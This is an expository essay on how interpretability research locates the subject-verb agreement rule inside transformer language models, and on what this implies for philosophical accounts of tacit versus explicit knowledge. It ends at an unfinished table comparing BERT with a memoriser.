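# Locating the Subject-Verb Agreement Rule in a Language Model, and What It Shows About Tacit and Explicit Knowledge

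## The agreement rule and the parts of a language model

A present-tense verb in English takes the number of its subject, as in "the key is" and "the keys are", so a sentence can begin "The key to the cabinets is" but not "The key to the cabinets are". Linguists call this subject-verb agreement. Language models, which are neural networks trained to predict the next word of a text, usually follow the rule, although nobody programmed it into them. Training only adjusts a very large set of numerical weights gradually to improve the predictions. Whatever produces the right verb must therefore lie somewhere in those weights. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside such networks, have spent years looking for it.

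English shows only a small part of what agreement can involve. As Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) note in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, a study of agreement in 29 languages, English marks it only in the third-person singular: "she walks", but "I walk", "you walk", "they walk". The verb "to be" keeps a few more forms. A sentence like the one about the key therefore requires only a choice between two words.

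Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, describe the minimum that any mechanism must do to choose the correct verb form. It has to register and store the subject's number, carry that information to the point where the verb comes next, and favour the matching form. In the example, the mechanism must mark "key" as singular, keep that information through "to the cabinets", and then rank "is" above "are". Most of the difficulty is in identifying the subject, because the string of words has no label showing which noun it is.

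### Why the nearest noun is not enough

Counting which words tend to follow which is not enough to get agreement right in every sentence. An n-gram model uses such counts to estimate the next word from a fixed number of words just before it. *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016) gives an example that begins "The building on the far right that's quite old and run down is". Ten words separate "building" from its verb, so a short window would miss the subject. English sets no limit on such insertions, so no fixed window is long enough for every sentence.

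A rule that the verb agrees with the most recent noun works for "The bank building" but fails for "The key to the cabinets", where the most recent noun is plural and the subject is singular. A noun that stands between subject and verb and differs from the subject in number is called an agreement attractor, and the rule fails whenever the last noun before the verb is an attractor. Agreeing with the first noun is no better in general. The next verb should be plural after "The toys of the boy" but singular (such as "likes") after "The toys that the boy", although the two phrases differ by only one word.

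Attractors are uncommon in ordinary text, so overall accuracy is a poor guide. Linzen and colleagues drew about 1.35 million test cases from Wikipedia and trained one network on only the nouns that preceded each verb, in order. It still chose correctly about 95% of the time. On sentences whose last noun was an attractor, its error rate rose to 46% (40% for a version that also received pronouns and names). A network of the same type given all the words made errors in about 6% of those sentences. With four attractors in a row, the error rate was roughly 18% for the full network and up to 84% for the noun-based ones. The full network evidently used information from words like "of" and "that" which the nouns alone do not supply.

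That network had trained on the number task itself. The 2016 models that trained only to predict the next word did much worse. One with a billion parameters erred on 28.5% of sentences with a single attractor, and Linzen and colleagues concluded that next-word prediction was too weak a signal to teach the rule. But *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2020), a review of the field, describes later networks that learned from next-word prediction alone and reached high accuracy in English, Hebrew, Italian and Russian. Pythia-1B, a small, modern open model, gets both the singular-subject and plural-subject versions of a sentence right in about 95% of the pairs that Yao and colleagues tried. Its errors fall on sentences with attractors. People make the same mistake in speech and in comprehension, and they make it more often when the attractor is plural, as in "The key to the cabinets are."

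A good score doesn't show which rule a network has learned. *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) trained networks to turn past-tense sentences into the present, using examples in which "agree with the subject" and "agree with the most recent noun" gave identical answers. The networks were then tested on sentences where the two rules gave different answers, such as "My newt near the elephants runs", and they systematically failed to generalise by the subject. These networks were trained for one narrow task, whereas the ordinary text used to train a language model does contain attractors. But the result shows that a network can fit every example it has seen while following the wrong rule, which is a reason to look at what happens inside it.

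### Following the sentence through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Pythia-1B, a small one, has 16 layers, each with 8 attention heads and 8,192 MLP neurons (both explained below).

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose that "The key to the cabinets" gives five tokens, one per word. The network replaces each token with a list of numbers, called its embedding, which has 2,048 entries in Pythia-1B. The embedding of "key" is the same in every sentence because the network has not yet used the surrounding words, but it can already encode grammatical number. When Linzen and colleagues examined the embeddings their older network had learned, the main direction of variation among nouns matched the distinction between singular and plural almost perfectly. That network had no access to the letters in a word, so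 it could not have used the final "-s".

From here each of the five positions has its own running list of numbers, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel. It does no processing itself. Each layer takes its input from the stream (the field says that the layer "reads") and adds its result back in ("writes"), so that at any depth

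stream = embedding + the sum of everything that earlier layers have added.

Nothing disappears from the stream unless a later layer adds something that cancels it. Because the stream is a sum, researchers can also ask what each part contributed, which is why so much of the research on agreement uses this picture.

A transformer with no layers would go straight from embedding to prediction, and Elhage and colleagues point out that such a model can at best learn which word tends to follow which. After "cabinets" it would favour "are". A transformer predicts the verb in the stream of the word just before it, here "cabinets", but the information that determines whether the verb is singular or plural is three positions back, in the stream of "key".

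Attention heads move information between positions. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) explains the steps for non-specialists. From the stream at "cabinets", the head computes a list of numbers called a query. From the stream at every position so far, including "cabinets", it computes a key (unrelated to the word "key" in the sentence) and a value. It multiplies the query with each key, entry by entry, and adds up the products, so a better match gives a higher total. A function called softmax turns these totals into weights that sum to one. The head then takes the weighted sum of the values and adds it, after one more transformation, to the stream at "cabinets". The weights determine which positions the information comes from, and the values determine what is copied. A head that puts most of its weight on "key" and copies number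 moves the information that agreement requires. One that put its weight on "cabinets" and copied number would help to produce an attraction error.

A single round of attention is still a crude way to find the subject. According to Elhage and colleagues, a model with one attention layer and no other layers combines word-pair counts with patterns of the form "A ... B C", such as "key ... cabinets is". That pattern would help with "The key to the cabinets is", but it would wrongly favor "is" in "Next to the key the cabinets are", where the nouns come in the same order but "cabinets" is the subject. To tell such cases apart, a network has to use several layers, building up some information about the sentence's structure before it moves the subject's number to the position where it predicts the verb.

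After the heads, each layer has an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on every position separately. Each of its units, called MLP neurons, computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and passes it through a non-linear function that typically damps weak or negative sums. The neuron then adds its own fixed list of numbers, scaled by the result, to the stream. In this way, a neuron can convert one kind of information into another. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, found a clear example in Gemma 2B, an open model from Google. One attention head in layer 13 adds a signal for the subject's number to the last stream. Neuron 2069 in the same layer's MLP responds to that signal, so its activation rises when the subject is plural and falls below zero when the subject is singular. (Neurons in Gemma can take large negative values.) The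 neuron's contribution favours "are" and "were" when its activation is positive, and "is", "has" and "was" when it is negative.

At the top of the network, a last transformation turns the stream at "cabinets" into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For the choice between two verb forms most of this drops out. Softmax divides by the same total for every token, so

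log p(is) − log p(are) = score(is) − score(are).

The network gets the verb right if the difference is above zero. Anything a layer adds to the stream can raise or lower the difference. Many parts affect it at once, and some lower it, which favors the wrong verb.

### What "where" can mean

The question of where the agreement rule is located in the model is somewhat vague, and researchers have answered it in terms of different kinds of units. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) surveys these units, each of which has drawbacks.

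A layer is the coarsest unit. Pythia-1B has only 16 layers, so even slow methods can check them all. But each layer carries many kinds of information at once, so knowing that grammatical number passes through layer 13 explains little about how it does so.

Each layer acts at every word, so locating the rule also requires a position in the sentence. *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number* (Hao and Linzen, 2023) shows this with BERT, an older transformer that fills in a missing word using the words on both sides. Reversing the encoding of number at layer 8, partway up the network, raised BERT's rate of wrong verbs from 8% to 85% when done at all positions, but only to 42.5% when done at the subject alone. The rest of the information was evidently at other positions. It had spread when the sentence held a second clue to the subject's number, like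 "admires" in "The author that admires the teachers is happy". Without such a clue, it stayed with the subject well into the middle layers. By the last layer, it was at the verb.

Attention heads are a popular unit because there are few of them (128 in Pythia-1B) and because they connect words. But a head's output is itself a long list of numbers. Nearly every head does several unrelated things, and its activations alone do not show which of them matters for the verb.

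Single neurons are smaller parts, and Pythia-1B's MLPs contain 131,072 of them. A neuron usually responds to several things that have no evident connection, though Gemma's neuron 2069 comes fairly close to representing "plural subject" and nothing else. The leading explanation is that networks have more features to represent than they have neurons, so they store each feature as a pattern across many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many patterns. This is called distributed representation, and the form in which the patterns outnumber the neurons is called superposition. Beckmann and Queloz explain that superposition works because a space with many dimensions has room for an enormous number of patterns that barely overlap, and because only a few features matter in any one text. It also causes some interference between patterns and makes neurons hard to interpret one at a time.

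Looking for the rule in sets of neurons instead of single neurons is also difficult. *n* neurons form 2ⁿ possible sets, which is far too many to try. A set may also be harder to interpret than a single neuron when each neuron in it serves many purposes.

Most recent work therefore also looks for directions. Multiplying each number in a list of activations by a weight and adding the results gives a single number, and the weights define a direction in the space of all possible activations. A number direction is one that separates sentences with singular subjects from sentences with plural subjects. Ferrando and Costa-jussà found such a direction when they looked for the line along which the output of their layer-13 head varied most. A direction can exactly capture a distributed feature even when no single neuron does. But the weights that define it are not part of the network. The researcher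 has to compute them from examples, and there are infinitely many possible directions, so a direction that separates singular from plural in the examples might be one the network doesn't use.

None of these units does everything agreement needs, because the model registers number, carries it and favours a verb form at different depths and at different words. A full answer therefore has to trace a path through several units. In *Learning to Agree*, Hanna treats the transformer as a graph whose nodes are heads and MLPs, and looks for a circuit, the smallest part of the graph that still gets agreement right. In Pythia-160m, a smaller relative of Pythia-1B, the circuit includes one head in layer 6 that passes information about number to the MLPs of layers 8 to 10 and directly to the output.

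These senses of "where" can all apply to one finding. In Gemma 2B, a correct answer could name the layer, the head, the direction of the head's output, the neuron that responds to it, or the route through all of them. But these answers support different claims. For example, a neuron that responds to grammatical number may be one of several that do, so removing it may change little.

### The two questions

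Researchers looking for the agreement rule must first determine empirically which parts of a network produce the right verb. To do this, they have to distinguish the parts that the network uses from those that merely vary with the subject's number. Mueller and colleagues warn that the latter are common and that methods that test only for correlation pick them up.

Suppose someone finds the head, the direction and the neurons, and can change the verb by changing them. A philosophical question then remains: does the network merely behave as the rule prescribes, have the rule tacitly, or represent it explicitly? Budding (2025) takes up this question in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, drawing on the philosopher Martin Davies. Budding's main argument concerns facts, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. Budding uses subject-verb agreement as the example of a rule that a network might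 learn and that explainability methods, the techniques for finding out how a network arrives at its output, might then locate.

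## What it would take for a network to have the rule

In the weakest sense, a network has a rule if its behaviour conforms to that rule, whatever happens inside the network. Any given behaviour conforms to more than one rule. Budding gives the example of a network that correctly classifies pictures of cats and dogs. Its behaviour may conform both to a rule about ears (pointed for cats, floppy for dogs) and to a rule about pupils (slit for cats, round for dogs). A picture of a dog with floppy ears and slit pupils would show which rule fits better, much as the sentence about the newt and the elephants did for agreement. But even the better rule would only describe what the network does. It would not show what inside the network produces the behaviour, or what to change in order to alter it.

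Explicit representation requires far more. Some older AI systems, such as Cyc, keep their rules in a database of statements written by people. To answer a question, such a program retrieves the relevant statement and acts on it, so the statement is one of the causes of the answer. An agreement program of this kind would contain a line like "if the subject is plural, use the plural form" and consult it before every verb. A stored statement that the system consults is the clear case of explicit representation, though philosophers disagree about what else counts. Budding denies that neural networks have explicit rules in this sense. The weights determine how a network processes a sentence, and a single weight rarely corresponds to any rule.

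Tacit knowledge, as Davies defines it, lies between the two. A network with tacit knowledge of a rule contains no statement of it, but a single internal cause produces the network's behavior in all the cases the rule covers. The notion comes from an older dispute about human speakers.

### Rules that speakers cannot state

Most adult English speakers say "the keys are" without thinking about it, and many could not explain why. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* notes that people who supposedly know the grammar of their language can rarely say what they know, and that this knowledge is largely inaccessible to consciousness. Philosophers and linguists call it "tacit knowledge" to distinguish it from ordinary knowledge, such as knowing that Chicago is in Illinois. The linguist Noam Chomsky proposed in 1965 that speakers have such knowledge and that it guides what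 they say.

Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, asked what this claim could mean. He imagined two schools in Denmark that teach English from different grammars, one in the Latin tradition and one by the linguist Otto Jespersen. The two grammars allow exactly the same sentences, which makes them "extensionally equivalent", and the boys from both schools sound alike. Both grammars fit the speech of every boy, as the law of falling bodies fits a falling stone. They also fit the speech of native speakers, who learned neither. But each grammar guides only the boys who learned it and can state it.

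Chomsky's claim requires something between fitting a rule and being guided by one, where speakers follow a rule they can't state. Quine accepted that speakers must have some general habit of building sentences, since nobody learns every sentence separately. He doubted that native speakers unconsciously use one grammar and not another that allows the same sentences. Saying that the rival grammars would be absurdly complicated doesn't help, because a linguist could then choose the simplest grammar and make no claim about speakers' minds. Chomsky's claim adds something only when there are at least two workable grammars to choose between.

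Two grammars can divide the same three-part sentence differently, one grouping A with B and the other grouping B with C. Quine argued that linguists can't find out which grouping is real by asking native speakers, because the linguists don't yet know what would make a grouping real and so don't understand the question themselves. He allowed that speakers' other dispositions, meaning their tendencies to behave in observable ways in specified circumstances, might favor one grammar. For example, speakers might accept some ways of transforming the sentence and reject others. But someone had to specify which dispositions would count. About forty years later, King wrote in *Quine and Chomsky* that most of the field thinks Chomsky answered Quine adequately, but argued that he had not.

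Language models raise the same difficulty, since a model could produce identical verbs by using the agreement rule or a very long list of which verb form goes with which noun.

### A language of one hundred sentences

Gareth Evans (1981) tried to make the choice between equivalent theories empirical. *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?* (Wright, 1986) sets out his example in detail. A tiny language has ten names (*a*, *b*, *c* and so on) and ten predicates (*F*, *G*, *H* and so on). Each sentence consists of one predicate and one name, so there are 100 sentences. If *a* stands for John and *F* applies to bald things, then *Fa* is true if and only if John is bald.

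One theory of this language is a list of 100 axioms (basic statements), each giving the meaning of one whole sentence. A second theory has 21 axioms. Ten state what the names stand for, ten state what the predicates apply to, and the last combines them by stating that a sentence is true if and only if its predicate applies to the thing named. Both theories assign the same meanings to all 100 sentences, so they are equally good by Quine's standard of fit.

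Evans proposed that to know an axiom tacitly is to have a certain disposition. A speaker tacitly knows that *a* stands for John if and only if the speaker has a disposition of this form:

for every predicate φ and every property ψ, if the speaker tacitly knows that φ applies to exactly the things that are ψ, and hears φ*a*, then the speaker will judge that the utterance is true if and only if John is ψ.

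On its own this would not favour the shorter theory, because one could describe the same behaviour with 100 dispositions, one per sentence. Evans therefore used "disposition" in what he called a full-blooded sense, to mean the underlying state that causes the behaviour. The list theory then requires the speaker to have 100 such states, while the shorter theory requires only 20, one for each word. In the shorter theory, each sentence has two states that help cause the response to it, and each state helps cause the responses to ten sentences.

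Evidence about learning and loss can show which description is right. Someone with a state for each word who has learned *Fa*, *Fb* and *Ga* should understand *Gb* without being taught it, while someone with a list would have to learn it separately. If illness or forgetting destroys the state for *a*, the person should stop understanding all ten sentences that contain *a*, whereas someone with a list could lose any one sentence and keep the rest. Evans thought that a full account of the brain would settle which description is right. Wright replied that we would use the evidence about learning and loss to decide which account of the brain to accept.

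Wright also objected that Evans had not explained what the axioms describe. The shorter theory has 21 axioms, but Evans counted only 20 states. The axiom about combining has no state because, by Evans's definitions, a speaker with the right dispositions for *a* and for *F* already understands *Fa*. Yet without that axiom the theory would yield nothing about any sentence. Evans's definitions are also circular, since each name's disposition refers to tacit knowledge of predicates, and each predicate's to tacit knowledge of names. Finally, Wright saw no reason why evidence about causes should favour a theory of meaning. One could keep the list of 100 and add, as a separate biological claim, that a single brain state contributes to every sentence containing *a*.

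### Learning, loss and revision

In the title of a 1987 paper, Davies asked whether a five per cent difference can matter. The difference is a single axiom. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020), an essay on a philosophy blog, explains that besides the theories with 100 and 21 axioms, there is a third with 20. This theory has no separate axiom for combining names with predicates, because each predicate's axiom already covers that. For example, the axiom for *F* states that a sentence combining *F* with any name is true if and only if the thing named is bald.

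Learning and loss distinguish the 100-axiom theory from the two shorter ones, but they are less useful for choosing between the 20-axiom and 21-axiom theories, because on either one a speaker who loses a word loses ten sentences. Davies proposed looking at revision, meaning what else changes when a speaker changes one thing. Suppose people began to use these sentences as denials, so that *Fa* came to mean that John is not bald. A speaker with a separate state for combining words could make one change that would alter all 100 sentences. A speaker whose states match the 20-axiom theory would have to make ten changes, one per predicate, and could make some of them without the others.

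Looking at revision also helps when the pattern of loss is misleading. Davies imagined a speaker who stores 100 separate facts in a memory laid out as a grid of ten rows and ten columns. Two kinds of nutrient, supplied along the rows and columns, keep the cells alive. When the supply to a row or column fails, the speaker forgets ten sentences that share a word, just as if they had lost the word itself. But the nutrient supply does not depend on what the cells contain. If the speaker came to believe that *Fa* meant something else, their beliefs about the other nine sentences with *a* would not change. In Davies's view this speaker does not tacitly know the shorter theory, because the causes that group the sentences are not sensitive to the information in them.

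According to the blog essay, revision may not settle the matter, since somebody might invent a similar story in which revisions also spread for the wrong reason. Davies had not given a general account of what makes a cause informational and not merely physical, but we can draw a practical lesson without one. Damage to a network can disrupt many verbs at once for reasons unrelated to grammatical number, so a large loss of accuracy is weak evidence of a shared rule. Changing what a part carries from singular to plural, and checking whether the verbs change accordingly, is more informative.

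Evans did not think that tacit knowledge was a kind of belief. Wright explains why with the example of a rat that has learned to avoid a poisonous food. A person who believes that the food is poisonous can avoid it, warn the family, take small doses to build up resistance or put it in an enemy's tea. The rat can only avoid it, so calling its state a belief adds nothing to saying that it has a disposition to avoid the food. Evans thought that tacit knowledge of language was similar, because speakers use it only to speak and understand. A linguist who believes that "scissors" is plural can teach this to a student or set an exam question on it, but the state that makes an ordinary speaker say "the scissors are" has no such uses. The blog essay concludes that tacit knowledge is not knowledge at all, because it has no connection to reasons, justification or concepts. Budding leaves that dispute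 aside and uses the established term for a type of causal structure, which a network could have whether or not we call it knowledge.

### Ninety-six links or one shared step

Evans's comparison also applies to agreement. Suppose a network must choose between "is" and "are", "has" and "have", or "runs" and "run". The subject is one of 16 nouns, each in the singular or the plural, so there are 32 noun forms and 32 × 3 = 96 combinations of a noun form and a verb. To keep the example simple, the subject is the only noun in the sentence, so the network does not have to find it.

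One possible network has 96 separate links, such as one from "keys" and "be" to "are" and another from "keys" and "have" to "have". Another network attaches a number label to each of the 32 noun forms, singular for "key" and plural for "keys". A single shared step then uses the label to favour the verb form with the same number. This network also has to store which form of each verb is singular. The two networks produce the same verb form in all 96 cases.

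A third arrangement corresponds to Davies's theory with 20 axioms. The nouns have the same 32 labels, but each verb has its own step for using them. The network has one agreement step for "be", one for "have" and one for "run", which happen to work in the same way, but it has no general agreement step.

A researcher who can make a lasting change to one inner item would see different results:

| Inner organisation | Item changed | Verb choices that flip |
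|---|---|---|
| 96 separate links | The link for "keys" with "be" | 1 |
| 32 labels, one shared step | The label of "keys" | 3 |
| 32 labels, one step per verb | The step for "be", reversed | 32 |
| 32 labels, one shared step | The shared step, reversed | 96 |

A change that flips three choices shows that the network stores the number of "keys" in one place and uses it for all three verbs, so the network has more than a list. But that stored number applies to only one noun, and the agreement rule covers all nouns. Only the change that flips all 96 choices acts on something as general as the rule.

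Many experiments on real models alter activations, which last only while the network processes one text. Such a change can flip only the verb in that text, even if the network has a shared step. To find out whether a part is shared, the researcher has to make the corresponding change at the same place in many sentences and check whether it still flips the verb. In a network with 96 separate links, the change would have to be made at a different place for each combination.

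The arrangements also differ in how they learn. Suppose that training adds a new noun, "blickets", but only in sentences with "are". The network with one shared step and the network with one step per verb each need only a plural label for the noun to choose "have" and "run" correctly. The network with 96 links would need to learn two more links. Success with new combinations is therefore evidence against a bare list, but it does not show that a single step handles every verb. A new verb would better test whether one does.

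Wright's complaint about circularity has a counterpart here. An activation is a number label only if some later step uses it as one, and a later step is an agreement step only if it responds to number labels. To find the mechanism, a researcher therefore has to find both the label and the step that uses it.

### Davies's three constraints

In 1990 Davies turned to neural networks and set out three constraints on tacit knowledge: semantic description, causal systematicity and syntactic structure. Budding adopts them in a modified form.

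The semantic description constraint requires the network's inputs and outputs to represent something, so that one can describe them by their content and group them by what they have in common. Budding thinks language models satisfy this easily, because their inputs and outputs are sequences of words, which conventionally refer to things. Agreement fits the constraint a little awkwardly, because "scissors" is grammatically plural even when there is only one pair, so grouping subjects by grammatical number is not quite grouping them by meaning. But Davies asks only that an input register or represent something, and having a plural subject seems to qualify.

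The main constraint is causal systematicity. For input-output pairs that share a pattern, Davies asks whether the network contains "a component mechanism or processor that operates as a causal common factor" for all of them (quoted in Budding). In the agreement example, the shared step is such a factor. A network is causally systematic only relative to a pattern, so the claim that it is systematic is incomplete unless the pattern is stated. For example, a network with 32 labels and one step per verb is causally systematic relative to the pattern "plural subjects take 'are'", but not relative to "verbs agree with their subjects".

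The common factor must also correspond to the pattern, not just take part in every case. The last transformation in a transformer takes part in choosing every verb, but it is not the agreement rule, because it takes part in every other prediction too. Budding therefore expects an intervention on a common factor to change all the cases that share the pattern and leave other cases unchanged. Following Davies, Budding does not require the factor to have a description that people can understand, although finding one would make the result more useful.

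Davies uses "syntactic" to refer to the physical properties of an input that determine what the input causes. As Budding points out, this sense has nothing to do with subjects, verbs or word order, so the term "syntactic structure" is misleading in a discussion of grammar. For example, the owner of a vending machine cares that a coin is worth one euro, but the machine responds to the coin's weight and diameter, which are its syntactic properties in Davies's sense. The machine works because all one-euro coins have that weight and diameter and other coins do not.

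The constraint requires that inputs of the same semantic type share a property of this kind, and that this property causes the same mechanism to process them all. For agreement, all inputs with plural subjects would need to share something physical, such as a pattern of activation, that engages the mechanism. Otherwise the mechanism could not respond to plural subjects as a group.

### Patterns that change with context

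Davies denied that networks with distributed representations could satisfy the third constraint. In a conventional computer program, the symbol for a word is the same wherever it occurs. In a distributed network, the pattern of activation for a word varies with the context. Budding's example is the word "coffee", which is likely to have different patterns in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Davies argued that no single pattern is common to all the inputs that contain "coffee", so nothing guarantees that they go to the same mechanism. Without a shared property, the network lacks the causal common factor that tacit knowledge requires.

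Davies's *Concepts, Connectionism, and the Language of Thought* argues that if we are thinkers who have concepts and draw inferences, as we ordinarily assume, then our thinking uses an inner language. Connectionism, the programme of modelling the mind with neural networks, is opposed to the hypothesis of an inner language. If both claims are right, connectionism also conflicts with our ordinary view of ourselves.

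Budding replies that the third constraint, which requires the inputs to share an identical property, is too strict for language models. Budding proposes that the network need only map similar inputs to nearby regions of the space of activations, so that it can detect their similarity and process them in the same way. According to Budding, the embedding layer does this by assigning similar lists of numbers to words with similar meanings.

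Relying on the embedding layer has two problems. First, a transformer's embeddings ignore context, so Davies's example does not arise there. Differences due to context appear only in later layers, so a reply to Davies has to work for those layers. Second, closeness between embeddings is the wrong kind of similarity for agreement. The network must treat "keys" the same way as "elephants" and differently from "key", even though "keys" is much closer in meaning to "key".

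A made-up network with only three activations per word makes this clearer. Suppose it has these patterns:

- "keys" in one sentence: (2, 5, −1)
- "keys" in another sentence: (2, −3, 4)
- "key" in a third sentence: (−2, 5, −1)

The two patterns for "keys" are about 9.4 apart, but the first of them is only 4 from the pattern for "key". A step that treated nearby patterns alike would therefore group a plural noun with a singular one. But the first number in each pattern is 2 for both patterns for "keys" and −2 for "key", so a step that responded only to that number would classify all three correctly.

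This suggests a better reply to Davies than the one about closeness. Two patterns can differ in most respects and still have a property in common, as these do by agreeing along one direction. In a real network, the shared property would usually be a weighted sum of many activations. If a later step responds to that sum, all the plural inputs have a property that determines how the network processes them, which is close to what Davies originally asked for. Hao and Linzen's experiments, in which reversing the encoding of number in BERT produced wrong verbs, are a reason to take this possibility seriously.

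The reply must be restricted to sums that the network itself uses. Pythia-1B has 2,048 numbers for each word, so a researcher could almost certainly find weights that divide 32 noun forms into any two groups, even random ones. If every such sum counted as a shared property, nearly every network would satisfy the constraint.

In addition to closeness, Budding cites experiments on facts in which a change made for one sentence carried over to its paraphrases. This suggests that the sentences share some processing even though their patterns are not identical. Davies argued that there is no shared property and therefore no shared mechanism. Budding reasons in the opposite direction, starting from evidence of a shared mechanism and inferring that the inputs must be similar enough to engage it. That inference is sound, but its support comes from the evidence about the mechanism, and the weakened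 constraint adds little. Closeness cannot guarantee common processing as an identical property would, because two nearby patterns can fall on different sides of a boundary where the network's processing changes. Budding acknowledges that it is difficult to confirm that similar inputs follow identical pathways.

So the weakened constraint is not functionally equivalent to the original, although Budding describes it that way. The conclusion that a language model could have tacit knowledge still stands, because Davies's argument against it fails. Whether a particular model has tacit knowledge depends on causal systematicity, and testing for that requires experiments on the model.

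### Networks and look-up tables

Another objection, made in a 1998 article in *Synthese*, is that causal systematicity, as Davies defines it, counterintuitively groups distributed networks with look-up tables. A look-up table stores a separate answer for each input, like the network with 96 separate links. No entry serves more than one case, so by Davies's criterion the table has no tacit knowledge of the rule. If Davies is right that distributed networks have no causal common factor either, they fail the criterion for the same reason.

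But a table and a distributed network are very different. A table has no answer for a combination it doesn't contain, while a distributed network can often handle new ones. Changing one entry in a table also leaves the others unaffected, whereas a distributed network uses the same weights for many cases, so changing them for one case tends to affect others. A criterion for something between conformity and explicit representation should distinguish the two.

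The objection is weaker if Davies was wrong and distributed networks can have common factors, but it still applies to networks that fall in between. Suppose the 96 choices depend on 20 overlapping pathways, each contributing to a dozen or so. No single factor is common to all the choices, so on a strict reading the network fails, as the table does. Treating causal systematicity as a matter of degree would avoid this, and Budding's remarks on specificity and generalisation suggest this approach. In a perfectly systematic network, an intervention would affect every case of the right type and no others, and real networks can come more or less close to this. A researcher could then report how many of the 96 choices one change affects, and how many unrelated predictions it disturbs, without declaring the rule simply present or absent.

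The 1998 article instead revised the definition of causal systematicity and connected it with the idea that one physical state can underlie several dispositions. It also separated two questions that Davies's approach treats as one: whether a single rule has causal effects of its own, and whether the rule is psychologically real. According to the article, a rule might be real without having such effects.

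Wright had made a related suggestion in 1986, using the example of homing pigeons. To explain how pigeons find their way home, one could write a program that solves the problem from the information available to a pigeon, then investigate how the bird's body carries it out. This wouldn't require the pigeon to know the program, or each axiom of the program to correspond to one state of the bird. If the same holds for agreement, a network could embody the rule without any single part corresponding to it, and a search for one component would miss it. But this makes Quine's question harder to answer, since Evans and Davies relied on separate inner states to decide between equivalent theories. Wright admitted that philosophers urgently needed to clarify what it means for a system to embody information.

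## From test sentences to candidate locations

Researchers first check that a network's verbs follow the agreement rule, using sentences where simpler rules give the wrong answer. They then search the network's activations for places that carry the subject's number.

### Minimal pairs and how to score them

Yao and colleagues tested Pythia-1B on pairs of unfinished sentences such as these:

- "The key to the cabinets", which should continue with "is"
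- "The keys to the cabinets", which should continue with "are"

The two sentences form a minimal pair because they differ only in the subject's number. Any difference between the network's predictions must therefore come from that one word. "Cabinets" is an attractor only in the first sentence. In half of the pairs the second noun is singular, so the attractor is in the sentence with the plural subject.

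The network passes a pair only if both of these hold:

p(is | The key to the cabinets) > p(are | The key to the cabinets)

p(are | The keys to the cabinets) > p(is | The keys to the cabinets)

Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the network gets both sentences right. A network that always prefers "is" gets only one sentence right in every pair, as does a network that makes the verb agree with the most recent noun, so both have an accuracy of 0%. Flipping a coin for each sentence gives 25%. Early in training, the Pythia models preferred the singular verb after every subject, and their accuracy was below 2%. Counting each sentence separately would have given them about 50%.

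Accuracy records only which verb form is ahead. The agreement gap also records by how much. Call one sentence of the pair the base (*b*) and the other the source (*s*), and call the verb forms that agree with them *v_b* and *v_s*. Then, averaging over all pairs,

G^b = average of [log p(*v_b* | *b*) − log p(*v_s* | *b*)]

G^s = average of [log p(*v_b* | *s*) − log p(*v_s* | *s*)]

Both lines subtract the log probability of the source's verb from that of the base's verb, so a network that gets agreement right has a positive G^b and a negative G^s. If a network gives "is" a probability of 0.20 after "The key to the cabinets" and "are" a probability of 0.01, the gap for that sentence is log 20, or about 3.0. Pythia-1B's average gap on base sentences is 3.48, so the correct form is typically about 32 times as probable as the wrong one.

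The two measures can move in opposite directions. Between step 2,000 and the end of training, Pythia-1B's accuracy fell from 99.0% to 94.8% while its gap rose from 3.21 to 3.48. The model became more confident on average but got a few more sentences with attractors wrong.

### Memorised pairs and unfamiliar ones

The early tests used LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a sentence one word at a time and carries a memory forward as it reads. The LSTM that Linzen and colleagues trained on the number task made errors on only 0.83% of their Wikipedia sentences, but its error rate varied with sentence structure. With one attractor and no relative clause, the network erred 3.2% of the time. A relative clause that began with a word like "that" raised the rate to 9.9%, and one without such a word, as in "The landmarks this article lists here are", raised it to 25%. The network evidently relied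 on small grammatical words to find the subject. An LSTM of the same size that had trained only to predict the next word erred on 6.78% of all sentences and did worse than chance on the hardest ones. Guessing would have scored at chance, so attractors were biasing it towards the wrong verb.

Sentences from Wikipedia are also a weak test because a network can sometimes use meaning instead of grammar to choose the verb form. In "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark", it could choose "bark" because dogs, not neighbourhoods, bark. Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, removed such clues by replacing every content word with a random word of the same grammatical form. For example, "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". Their LSTMs, trained only on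 next-word prediction, chose the correct form in 81.0% of the original English sentences and 74.1% of the nonsense ones. A model that counted sequences of up to five words was correct on only 43.4% of the nonsense sentences.

The English averages combine two kinds of agreement, tested with only 41 original sentences. One kind is between two verbs joined by a word like "and". On the other, between a subject and its verb across an embedded clause, accuracy fell from 89.6% to 68.7% when the words stopped making sense, a larger drop than in the averages. Meaning had evidently been helping the network, but it helps people too. In the Italian part of the study, native speakers fell from 94.5% to 88.4%, and the LSTMs from 92.1% to 85.5%, so a drop on nonsense does not by itself show that a speaker or a network lacks the rule. Gulordava and colleagues also tested their English network on the attractor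 sentences from 2016. Its accuracy came close to that of the network trained on the number task itself, which suggests that the earlier next-word models did poorly because of how they were built and tuned.

A memorised list, like the network with 96 links, should fail on new combinations of noun and verb. To test this, researchers need to know which combinations the training text contained. Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*, therefore trained their own copies of BERT on Wikipedia. They combined 200 nouns, 336 verbs and 56 sentence frames into about 7.5 million nonsense sentences, such as "The sheepdog of basic needs providers reviews a damaging effect". They then compared BERT with a simple memoriser that picks whichever verb form occurred more often with that subject.

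| Error rate | BERT | Memoriser |
|---|---|---|
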